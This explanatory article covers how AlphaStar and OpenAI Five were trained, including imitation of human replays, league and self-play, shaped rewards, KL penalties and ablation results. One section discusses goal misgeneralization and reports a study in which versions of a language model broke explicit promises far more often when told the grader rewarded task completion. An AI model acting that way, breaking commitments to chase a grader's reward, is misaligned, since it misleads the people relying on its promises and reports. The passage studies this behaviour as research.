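# How AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were trained: human replays, leagues of opponents and shaped rewards

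## What were AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, and what could have shaped their behaviour?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are game-playing programs that reached professional level in 2019. DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, and the American laboratory OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. Both learned largely through reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely when it is followed by more reward than expected. People often cite them as examples of what reinforcement learning produces at large scale.

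The two programs were trained quite differently. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from recorded games, then trained by playing against a population of other agents. OpenAI Five started from random weights and played copies of itself, for a reward that its developers had written by hand. So when either program does something clever or odd, it isn't obvious what caused it.

### The two games

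StarCraft II is a war game, normally for two players. Each picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings, and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings, research and an army that can include hundreds of units. Both players act at the same time instead of taking turns. A player sees enemy units only where their own units can see them, so scouting matters. A player who loses all their buildings loses the game, which takes about ten minutes. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step.

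In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march constantly towards the enemy base, and heroes collect gold from them to buy better equipment. Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a structure inside the enemy base, and a game lasts around 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second, so it made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Five copies of one neural network played the five heroes, whereas a single AlphaStar network commanded a whole army.

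### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

A policy is the network's rule for choosing actions. The network assigns a probability to each available action based on what it has observed so far, and the program samples one. Reward is a number that the training software computes from events in the game. AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. OpenAI Five had a shaped reward, which also included points for events during the game, such as gaining gold or damaging enemy buildings.

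Both programs learned by a policy-gradient method. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives the idea in its barest form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces the output $y$ in situation $x$, $r$ is the reward for $y$, and $J$ is the average reward. The part after $r$ is the direction to change the parameters in to make $y$ more likely, and $r$ scales the size of that change.

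Both teams used actor-critic methods, which add a value function, an extra network output that predicts how much reward is still to come. Training then adjusts how likely the chosen actions are, in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the prediction. Suppose AlphaStar's value function predicts 0.2 at some point in a game, which means a 60% chance of winning if we ignore draws. A win is then 0.8 better than predicted, so training makes the actions taken after that point more likely, while a loss is 1.2 worse and makes them less likely.

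Winning or losing is a crude training signal. A won game contains thousands of actions, some of them blunders, and a reward for winning alone reinforces them all. It takes a great many games to reveal that the blunders tend to precede losses. OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months, according to a post OpenAI published after the system's last big match.

In self-play, an agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. OpenAI Five trained this way throughout. AlphaStar trained in a league, a population of learning agents and frozen past copies, and DeepMind trained some of the league's agents only to find weaknesses in the others.

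To measure progress, both teams used skill ratings, in which the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. Battle.net, the online service for StarCraft II, uses MMR (match-making rating). For players with well-established ratings $r_1$ and $r_2$, the model is

$$P(\text{player 1 wins}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{568}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. DeepMind compared its own agents on a version of Elo, which has the same shape but divides by 400. OpenAI used TrueSkill, with an agent that acts at random set to zero. An 80% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 480 points of MMR, about 340 of DeepMind's Elo, or 8.3 of TrueSkill. Comparing a rating on one scale with a rating on another is therefore meaningless.

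### The results, and the conditions attached to them

AlphaStar Final, the version DeepMind tested after 44 days of league training, reached 6,275 MMR with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings are in Grandmaster, the top league, and above those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The policy trained only by imitation averaged 3,699. The program played on four maps, under anonymous account names, against people who had opted in to the experiment. The final test added 30 games per race, starting from the ratings of a version from the middle of training. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the final ratings themselves from Blizzard's probability model. They checked the calculation on 200 matches by the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch and got 6,334, while Battle.net reported 6,336.

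A computer can click much faster than a person, so AlphaStar played under restrictions. It saw the game through a movable camera, as people do, and some information about enemy units outside the frame was hidden. It could issue at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, although one of these can count as up to three on the game's own counter, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). It acted about 110 milliseconds after an observation and decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later. It could still select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a human can. Wünsch judged the conditions very fair, but he was a member of the team and co-wrote the paper.

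None of this applies to the exhibition matches of December 2018, in which an earlier AlphaStar won all ten games against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. That version had no camera restriction and looser action limits, and it played one race on one map. An early prototype with a camera restriction later lost a game to Komincz.

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. The games lasted 38 and 21 minutes and used a restricted version of Dota 2. The program supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and the match excluded the Illusion Rune and three items (Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon) that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI had tried pools of up to 25 heroes, but play with the new heroes had reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was not improving fast enough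 to be ready for the match. The network also had no camera to move. It received about 16,000 values at once at every step, while a human has to click around the map and menus to find the same information. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the 250 or so typical of human vision.

Berner and colleagues accept that two games against one team is a small sample, and they followed the match with several days of public games, of which OpenAI Five won 99.4%. AlphaStar was evaluated in short anonymous tests, which Vinyals and colleagues say do not directly measure how exploitable the program would be if people could play it repeatedly.

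### Where could the behaviour have come from?

Suppose one of these programs pulls a wounded unit out of a fight. A recording of the game would not show which of several possible causes led to this behaviour. Retreating may have led to more reward in training. Perhaps human players retreat in that position and the policy learned to predict them. The opponents in training may have punished units that stayed, when other opponents would not have. A programmer's choices about the interface and the starting conditions may also have made retreat easy to learn.

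| Possible source | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Win, draw or loss, plus extra reward for following a strategy sampled from a human game | Winning, plus gold, experience, health, buildings and other events |
| Human replays | 971,000 games, for imitation at the start and as a continuing influence afterwards | None, except that the random variation of item purchases drew on what people usually buy |
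| Opponents | A league of agents with different roles | The current copy in 80% of games, past copies in 20% |
| Hand-written rules and environment | Camera and action limits; the choice of which features of a human game count as its strategy | Scripted item purchases, ability upgrades and courier; randomised starting conditions |

The rows overlap. AlphaStar's extra reward came from human replays, so it belongs in two of them. OpenAI Five's policy was trained without human replays, but the training still relied on human knowledge. Berner and colleagues chose what to reward based on team members' familiarity with the game, and they think the reward likely influenced the program's style of play. Experiments that remove one ingredient at a time are the best way to separate the effects of these sources, and both teams ran some.

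### Selected for reward, or aiming at reward?

Those experiments do not settle on their own whether the trained agents themselves aim at reward or victory. People call systems like these "reward maximisers", a phrase that combines two claims. One is that training selected the policy because it earned high reward. The other is that the agent now chooses its actions to get reward or to win, and would switch to a different action if that one began to lead there. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay based on a 2019 talk, uses "optimised" for the first and "optimising" for the second. A bottle cap, for example, is heavily optimised but isn't optimising for anything.

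A trained agent can keep its skills in a new setting but stop doing what it was rewarded for. In the small video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. In training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent became good at getting it. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

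The reward correctly favoured getting the coin, but in every training level going right earned exactly the same reward. Training therefore selected just as strongly for going right, which was apparently easier to learn. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay, argues more generally that selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably goes along with it. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, including PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five.

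This result may carry over only partly to StarCraft and Dota, because CoinRun is tiny and the effect is sensitive to the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of them, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Games of StarCraft and Dota vary enormously, so a shortcut as simple as "go right" would not have survived training, though subtler ones might have.

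Reinforcement learning can also produce an agent whose choices track what it believes will score well, so the example doesn't show that trained agents never aim at reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from partway through reinforcement learning and trained copies on documents that made opposite claims about what the grader, the automated scorer, rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. *Utility ≠ Reward* argues that a policy cannot pursue reward because it has no direct access to it, since reward enters only when training updates the policy and not when the policy picks an action.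 That fits both game programs, whose published lists of inputs include things like health and resources but not reward. It is too strong as a general rule, because a model can have beliefs about what gets rewarded.

Language models are trained on text that includes discussion of graders and training. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were exposed only to the game, so it is hard to see how either could have formed a belief about the reward process. Victory is a more likely aim than reward, since it is at least an event inside the game. A policy may also have no single aim. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes "kludges", bundles of narrower drives that each apply in some situations and together earn as much reward as one overarching goal would.

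We can't tell these possibilities apart by watching ordinary play, because they all lead to the same moves. AlphaStar's main reward was for winning. OpenAI Five was also rewarded for collecting gold, so in principle an agent aiming at reward could keep collecting it when an agent aiming at victory would finish the game. A policy made of habits would repeat whatever had been rewarded in similar positions, even if it now loses. To distinguish between them, we need a situation where they lead to different moves, as happened when the coin was no longer at the end of the level.

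## What did AlphaStar learn from human replays before reinforcement learning?

DeepMind tested AlphaStar's supervised policy, the network trained only to imitate human replays, in games against people. This makes the effect of imitation easier to isolate than other influences on AlphaStar's behaviour.

### The replays

A StarCraft II replay lists the commands that both players gave. The game can rerun them to reproduce the whole match, including what each player could see at any moment. Blizzard, the game's developer, publishes anonymised replays from its online ranking system. *StarCraft II* (2017) describes an early attempt to train networks on these replays of ranked games at every skill level. Fewer than one percent of the replays used came from Masters, the second-highest league.

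For AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues kept only games by players with an MMR above 3,500, the top 22%. That left 971,000 replays, from which they trained one policy for each race.

### Predicting what the human did

Imitation learning treats a replay as a long series of prediction problems. At each step the network receives what the player could see, and training makes the action that the player really took more likely. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a follow-up project at DeepMind, used the same procedure and wrote its loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

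$$L = -\sum_t \log \hat{\mu}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the player took, and $\hat{\mu}$ is the probability the network gave that action. If the network gave it a 25% chance, the step adds 1.39 to the loss, compared with 0.69 at 50%. Language models learn to predict text in much the same way.

An action in StarCraft has several parts, and the network predicts them one after another. It first predicts the type of action, such as moving or training a unit. It then predicts how long to wait before looking at the game again, whether to queue the command behind earlier ones, which units should carry it out, and the target. Each prediction can depend on the ones before it, so the choice of target can depend on which units will carry out the command. Because the network predicts the waiting time, it also learned the pace of human play.

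The loss has no term for winning, and the network learns to predict blunders just as it does good moves. Better prediction doesn't guarantee better play. Mathieu and colleagues compared an agent with an LSTM, the type of memory AlphaStar used, to one with no memory. The agent with memory ended with a lower loss, but it beat a built-in computer opponent in 70% of games, while the agent without memory won 84%.

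The network's design also greatly affected how well the agent played after learning from replays. Vinyals and colleagues added components one at a time, trained each version on replays, and tested it against the Elite bot, another built-in opponent. The simplest version won 0% of its games. Predicting the waiting time raised the win rate to 7%, and adding a pointer network, which picks units from a list, raised it to 36%. A transformer, which lets the network relate units to each other, raised it to 71%. Scatter connections, which place information about units at their positions on the map, raised it to 87%.

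### Fine-tuning on strong winners

After the main training, the team fine-tuned the network on a much smaller set of 16,000 games won by players above 6,200 MMR. In Protoss against Protoss, this raised the win rate against the Elite bot from 87% to 96%. The network still only predicted human actions, but the team had chosen those actions partly because they came from the winning side. As Mathieu and colleagues point out, this kind of fine-tuning already uses the reward.

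Mathieu and colleagues tried training on the best games from the start, using a larger dataset in which each game counts twice, once from each player's side.

| Games used for training | Player records | Win rate against the built-in bot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Above 3,500 MMR, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Above 6,000 MMR, wins and losses | 64,894 | 65% |
| Above 6,000 MMR, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
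| Above 3,500 MMR, then fine-tuning on wins above 6,200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Each row comes from a single trained model, but the differences are large. The network seems to need a large number of ordinary games to learn how StarCraft works before it benefits from a few excellent ones. It is less clear whether leaving out losses helps, because doing so also halved the data.

### What z contains

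People play StarCraft in very different ways, and a network often can't infer a player's plan from the current position alone. So Vinyals and colleagues also gave it a statistic, z, which they extracted from each replay for each player. One part of z is the build order, meaning the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed. The other part records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game.

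Since z summarises a whole game, it includes information about things the player hasn't done yet. Suppose two players have identical bases after two minutes, but one is about to attack and the other is about to expand. Without z, the network can only split its probability between the two plans, whereas with z it can learn how each is carried out. After this training, the network can be given the z of a particular human game to make it play a similar strategy. DeepMind later used z to give agents an extra reward.

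During imitation, the team set z to zero 10% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues don't explicitly say why, but it was probably so that the same network could also play without a hint. It needed to because the agents that DeepMind tested against people received no z and had to choose their own strategy.

### How good was imitation alone?

The supervised policy played 30 games with each race on Battle.net, starting from an unranked account. It reached 3,947 MMR with Terran, 3,607 with Protoss and 3,544 with Zerg. Its average rating, 3,699, was higher than that of 84% of human players.

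This rating is impressive for a program that had never received a reward for winning, but it is only a little above the minimum in its training data and about 2,500 points below the weakest players in the fine-tuning set. Under Blizzard's rating model, a player rated 6,200 would almost always beat the program.

Mathieu and colleagues describe the imitation policy as a smoothed version of all the players in the data. A mixture of thousands of people's habits may play worse than any one of the better players, whose decisions fit together. Mistakes probably also compound. After an error that a strong player wouldn't make, the policy is in a position that strong players rarely reach, so the replays contain fewer examples of how to recover.

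At this stage, Vinyals and colleagues wanted a varied policy more than a strong one, since an agent can only receive reward for things it tries. The supervised policy could build every unit in the game, and its play differed noticeably from one game to the next.

Reinforcement learning later added about 2,100 points for Terran, 2,300 for Zerg and 2,700 for Protoss. Terran was the strongest race after imitation, but Protoss had overtaken it by the end.

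### Did AlphaStar copy human spam clicking?

Human players have habits that don't help them win, such as spam clicking, which means issuing rapid commands that have little or no effect. Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts found that in one of the exhibition games of December 2018, Komincz reached his highest rate of actions early on, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*).

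AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute in those matches, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch. DeepMind attributed this lower rate partly to the replays, since the agent had started by imitating people. That is plausible because the network learned from the replays how long to wait between actions.

Aleksi Pietikäinen argued in a 2019 essay, which Boing Boing summarised that January, that AlphaStar picked up spam clicking from the replays and could not unlearn it. In his view, a strict limit on actions would have left too few for useful commands, so DeepMind had to set a loose one. He believed the agent then used the spare actions for bursts of superhuman control in battle, and won because of them.

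There is good evidence that AlphaStar acted in bursts. The exhibition agents could take up to 50 actions in five seconds if they stayed under 300 in a minute, so they could act slowly and then very fast. Korzekwa found 14 occasions on which AlphaStar averaged over 400 actions a minute for five seconds of combat. In 15 replays of matches between professionals, combat peaks were usually between 200 and 350 actions a minute. Some were higher, but these tended to include spam or routine orders to produce units, and Korzekwa could not confidently identify any human who exceeded 400 to 450 without them. The comparison relied on judging by eye what counted as combat.

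Five days after announcing the results, DeepMind acknowledged in a clarification that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both professionals. In the same post, DeepMind still attributes the victories to better decisions rather than faster clicking. That explanation is hard to accept in full because the fastest bursts came in the fights that decided games.

It is much less clear whether copied spam was the reason for the loose limit. Vinyals said at the time that the agents often repeated move commands, and he attributed this to imitation. But some human spam, such as Komincz's flicking between groups, had no direct equivalent in AlphaStar's action format, where selecting units is part of giving an order. Korzekwa also found no spam clicking in AlphaStar's combat peaks.

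DeepMind's later tests also suggest that imitation did not require a loose limit. The 2019 version's limit of 22 actions in five seconds was less than half the earlier burst limit. Vinyals and colleagues had the supervised policy play against itself under various limits and found that this one did not harm its play. In a smaller experiment with reinforcement learning, halving the limit lowered the agent's Elo only from 1,540 to 1,536. Doubling it lowered the rating to 1,411, possibly because training then focused more on fine control than on varied strategies.

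The newer limit applied to non-duplicate actions, so repeated identical clicks may not have counted towards it. If the old limit did count them, Pietikäinen could still be right about the 2018 agents.

The tighter limit changed how AlphaStar compared with people. By the game's count of effective actions, the final Protoss agent averaged 187 a minute and peaked at 587. Its human opponents averaged 165 and peaked at 1,814. In the exhibition matches, AlphaStar had shown a lower average than the professionals but faster bursts of effective actions. A raw human peak can be misleading, though. Korzekwa describes a top Zerg player who reached 600 actions a minute partly by holding down one key.

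The influence of human data may also explain why AlphaStar did not seem to exploit one of its advantages, the freedom to select units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues report this behavior and give this explanation, but their evidence is Wünsch's impression rather than a measurement.

### Learning from reward without playing

Every replay records who won, which imitation ignores. Mathieu and colleagues studied how much an agent could gain from this information without learning from any new games, which is called offline reinforcement learning. They used about 1.4 million games, again from players above 3,500 MMR, and trained each network to play all three races. During training, they also gave the network each player's rating as an input. During play, they set this input to its highest value so that the network would play like the best people.

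The successful methods began with imitation. In offline actor-critic, the network also learned to predict the winner from positions in human games, and was right at 72% of steps. Training then compared results with these predictions, as in ordinary actor-critic learning, but adjusted only the choice of action type and waiting time. The network's choice of units and targets still came from imitation. Another method, based on DeepMind's MuZero algorithm, kept the imitation policy and used a learned model of the game to search ahead during play.

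| Agent | Elo | Win rate against the built-in bot |
|---|---:|---:|
| AlphaStar supervised, one network for all races | 1,171 | 75% |
| AlphaStar supervised, one network per race | 1,280 | 82% |
| AlphaStar supervised, one network per race, fine-tuned | 1,545 | 94% |
| New imitation agent | 1,380 | 88% |
| New imitation agent, fine-tuned | 1,485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 | 98% |
| Imitation with MuZero search | 1,578 | 95% |
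| AlphaStar Final | 2,968 | 100% |

These ratings use the chess version of Elo with the bot fixed at 1,000, so they don't match the Elo figures in the 2019 paper. The main result of Mathieu and colleagues, a 90% win rate against AlphaStar's supervised policy, is against the weakest version of that policy, in the first row. The fine-tuned version with one network per race is nearly as good as their best agent. By these ratings, their agent would win about 55% of games between the two, although it has the harder job of playing every race with one network. The two offline methods in the table would win roughly 60% of games against the new fine-tuned imitation agent.

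Attempts to move further from human play mostly failed. When the win predictor was updated to follow the changing policy instead of staying fixed on human play, the agent improved at first and then got worse. Using search during training made the policy collapse onto a few actions whose value it overestimated. Replays can't correct such errors, because they don't show what happens after actions that people never take. The results of human games are also a poor guide to skill, because a weak player who beats another weak player would still lose to a professional who lost to another professional.

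AlphaStar Final, which did learn from its own games, was far stronger than all of these agents. It also used several orders of magnitude more computing power, so the gap can't be attributed to learning from those games alone.

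## How did human data steer AlphaStar during reinforcement learning?

AlphaStar was already a competent player when reinforcement learning began. This can make new strategies harder to find, because a player who is good at one strategy usually does worse at first with another.

Vinyals and colleagues describe a policy that has learned to build ground units and control them well in battle. If it tries air units, it handles them badly and loses games it would otherwise have won. Training then makes air units less likely, even if mastering them would make the policy stronger. To master them by luck, the agent would have to carry out a precise sequence of instructions over thousands of steps.

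David Choi of DeepMind, one of AlphaStar's lead developers, gives a similar example in a 2020 master's thesis. Banshees are Terran aircraft that can turn invisible, and they are strong against opponents who lack the right defences. The player must scout the opponent, put up several buildings, produce a Banshee, research its cloak, and move it in and out of danger, cloaking at the right moments. Choi argues that leaving out any step is worse than not trying at all, so an agent must discover the whole strategy at once or never. That is probably a little too strong, since a clumsy Banshee attack could still beat a weak opponent, but in self-play the opponent is about as good as the agent.

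Suppose a strategy depends on ten independent choices, and a policy makes each of them 1% of the time. All ten then occur together in one game in 10<sup>20</sup>. If a policy trained on human games makes each choice half the time, all ten occur together in about one game in a thousand, which is often enough for training to reinforce them.

### How the replays stayed in training

DeepMind used the replays in three ways after imitation learning ended. The simplest was to start every agent as a copy of the supervised policy. This gives the agent a range of human strategies, but reinforcement learning can erase them. If ground units are currently winning more games, training lowers the probability of building air units. The agent then tries air units less often, so it has fewer chances to learn when they are useful.

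The KL penalty counteracts this drift. It applied throughout reinforcement learning, and it was larger the further the agent's action probabilities were from those of the supervised policy. The agent could still change its play, but only where the gain in reward outweighed the penalty.

The third use of human data was through the statistic z, which summarizes the build order and units of one human game. In some games, the training software gave a main agent a z drawn at random from the human data and a pseudo-reward for following it. In other games, the agent received no z and chose its own strategy.

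The pseudo-reward for build orders depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. Suppose z lists four Protoss buildings in the order Pylon, Gateway, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core, and the agent builds a second Gateway before the Assimilator. The edit distance is 1, because deleting the extra Gateway makes the lists match. For the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present during the game, the team used the Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ between two lists. If the human built Stalkers and Immortals while the agent built Stalkers and Void Rays, the entries for Immortals and Void Rays differ, so the distance is 2.

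Part of AlphaStar's training rewarded agents for following a human plan whether or not the plan won. An agent that follows an air strategy from z can earn this pseudo-reward as soon as it builds the right things, long before it can win with them. It therefore keeps playing games with air units, and the reward for winning can gradually improve how it uses them.

Each type of pseudo-reward was active only 25% of the time, plausibly because an agent rewarded in every game for following z would have had too little incentive to abandon a failing plan.

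### What the full loss contained

AlphaStar's loss was a weighted sum. It included one policy loss and one value-function loss for the win reward, and each pseudo-reward had its own value function and losses. The sum also included the KL penalty and a standard entropy term, which discourages a policy from putting nearly all its probability on a few actions.

Because the value functions were separate, one reward could make an action more likely while another made it less likely. For example, following the human build order in a losing game might earn more pseudo-reward than predicted but lead to a worse result than predicted.

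AlphaStar's reward of +1, 0 or −1 for the result had no discount, so a win after thirty minutes was worth as much as a win after six. Many reinforcement learning systems multiply later rewards by a factor slightly below 1, which makes a quick win worth more than a slow one.

AlphaStar's reinforcement learning depended on more than human data. Thousands of games ran in parallel while the network kept changing, so the data always came from slightly outdated copies of the policy. A method called V-trace corrected for this by giving less weight to actions that the current policy had become less likely to take. During training, the value function also received the opponent's observations, which the policy did not. When Vinyals and colleagues removed the opponent's observations, the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents fell from 82% to 22%.

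### Learning from its own better play

Vinyals and colleagues also introduced the upgoing policy update, or UPGO, which gives extra weight to stretches of play that went better than expected. It moves the policy in the direction

$$\rho_t \,\bigl(G_t - V(s_t, z)\bigr)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z)$$

Here $V$ is the predicted result from a position, $\rho_t$ is a correction for outdated data, and $G_t$ is the "upgoing return":

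$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G_{t+1} & \text{if } Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, z) \ge V(s_{t+1}, z) \\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}, z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Q$ is the predicted result after taking a particular action. The formula uses what happened in the real game for as long as the agent's next action is at least as good as its average one. From the first worse action onwards, it uses the value function's prediction instead.

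Suppose the prediction is 0 at the start of an air attack, 0.2 after one good decision and 0.5 after another. The agent then blunders, the prediction falls to −0.3, and the agent plays worse and worse until it loses. If training used only the final result, both good decisions would be scored −1. UPGO instead scores both at 0.5, the prediction just before the blunder. This is 0.5 better than predicted for the first decision and 0.3 better for the second, so UPGO makes both more likely even though the agent lost. The blunder is scored 0.8 worse than predicted, so UPGO makes it less likely.

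UPGO helps with exploration because an agent's early attempts at a new strategy usually contain mistakes. In tests against fixed opponents, adding UPGO raised the average win rate from 73% to 82%.

Vinyals and colleagues call UPGO a self-imitation method. It reinforces the better parts of the agent's own games and uses no human replays, so it would work the same way for an agent that had never seen a human play. Human data affects UPGO only indirectly, by making the agent more likely to try something worth repeating.

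### What a KL penalty does to a rare move

How far can reward move a policy away from human play? For one common form of the KL penalty, there is an exact answer. Let $\pi_0$ be the supervised policy, $\pi$ the current policy, and $A(a)$ the advantage of action $a$, meaning how much better than predicted the result is after taking it. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a) A(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

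The second sum is the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(a)\, e^{A(a)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $A(a)$ and substitute the result into $J$. The terms in $\pi_0$ cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

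The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof for the reward of a whole sequence of actions.

Suppose the supervised policy makes a move 1% of the time, and that move has an advantage of 1 while every alternative has an advantage of 0. With a strong penalty of $\beta = 1$, the move stays rare, and its probability rises only to 2.7%. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.2$, it rises to 60%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 99.6%, so reward almost completely overrides human habit.

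An advantage of 1 is very large for AlphaStar, though, since it is the difference between an even game and a certain win. A move that raises the chance of winning by one percentage point has an advantage of 0.02, and with $\beta = 0.1$ its probability rises from 1% to just 1.2%. So the policy can depart sharply from human play in decisive moments while keeping to human habits where a single action matters little.

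Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as updating beliefs, with the original policy as the prior and reward as the evidence that revises it. Their paper is about language models, but the same mathematics applies to AlphaStar. They also point out that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever output scores highest, however small its lead. More exploration would not prevent this collapse. The KL penalty therefore helped AlphaStar discover strategies and also gave it an incentive to keep using several of them.

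Keeping an agent close to human play doesn't have to make it weaker. *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* tested search methods in chess and Go that penalized moving away from an imitation policy. These methods played better than imitation alone and also predicted strong humans' moves better.

### Which way round was AlphaStar's penalty?

KL divergence is not symmetrical, so the formula applies only if the penalty has the current policy first, as above. Vinyals and colleagues don't give the order, but two details suggest that the supervised policy came first. They call the method distillation, which usually means training a student network to match a teacher's probabilities, with the teacher first in the divergence. Their imitation stage also used a KL divergence, between human actions and the network's output, which only makes sense with the human actions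 first.

With the supervised policy first, the penalty is

$$\beta \sum_a \pi_0(a) \log \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

and the best policy has a different form:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_0(a)}{\lambda - A(a)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The move from the earlier example now rises from 1% to 10% with $\beta = 1$, to 80% with $\beta = 0.2$, and to 90% with $\beta = 0.1$.

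This version lets the probability of a rare move rise faster when the penalty is strong, but makes it harder for the policy to give up the alternatives. At $\beta = 0.1$, the other human moves keep 10% of the probability, compared with 0.4% under the more familiar formula, because the penalty becomes infinite if the policy completely drops a move that the supervised policy makes. That would suit DeepMind's aim of keeping a wide range of human strategies in play.

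For small advantages, the order hardly matters. The probability of the move that adds one percentage point to the chance of winning still rises to about 1.2%. So with either order, human habits persist where the choice of move has little effect on the chance of winning. The exact percentages do not apply to AlphaStar, because both formulas treat the advantages as fixed, while AlphaStar's advantages changed as it and its opponents changed how they played. The entropy term and the pseudo-rewards also affected the result.

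The penalty may also explain how "the human prior", as Vinyals and colleagues call it, discouraged AlphaStar from selecting units in inhuman ways. Such selections might save a little time, but each would incur a penalty. The ablations do not test this explanation because they measured playing strength, not selection habits.

AlphaStar's strategy still changed with the prior in place. Vinyals and colleagues found that the mix of units its agents built kept shifting during the 44 days of league training.

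### What happened when DeepMind removed the human data

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data by training versions of AlphaStar with different amounts of it and rating each version against a set of test agents. The last two columns below convert each gain in Elo rating into an expected win rate against the version in the row above. One column uses the logistic formula that the AlphaStar paper gives for its Elo ratings. The other uses the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi(\text{gap}/400)$, which the paper treats as roughly equal to the logistic formula, although the two differ noticeably.

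| Version | Elo | Gain | Win rate, bell curve | Win rate, logistic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No human data | 149 | | | |
| Supervised policy only | 936 | 787 | 98% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning from human starting weights | 1,020 | 84 | 58% | 55% |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 | 83% | 72% |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 | 140 | 64% | 59% |

After ten billion training steps, the agent with no human data still scored well below the game's "very easy" bot. On the same scale, that bot scores 418 and a bot that never acts scores 0.

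Reinforcement learning from human starting weights, without the other two uses of human data, improved on pure imitation by only 84 points. Adding the KL penalty raised the gain to 464 points, and adding z as well raised it to 604. To make much progress in this experiment, the agent evidently needed something to keep it near human play while it learned, as well as a good starting point.

The win rates are approximate because a single rating cannot fully describe how different kinds of player do against each other. By the bell curve, the supervised policy should beat the built-in Elite bot, rated 603, about 80% of the time, but it won more often when the team measured this directly.

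### How far does the experiment support the conclusion?

Vinyals and colleagues conclude that human data was critical to good performance with reinforcement learning. Their evidence is convincing for the system they built, but weaker for the broader claim that reinforcement learning could never master StarCraft II without replays.

One reason is the length of the runs. AlphaStar's training system processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent, so ten billion steps take around 2.3 days, whereas the full league trained for 44 days. Human data gives an agent a large head start, which will look important in a short experiment. With more time, an agent without replays might have caught up, or it might have stayed stuck. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 from random weights, but it trained for ten months and had a shaped reward.

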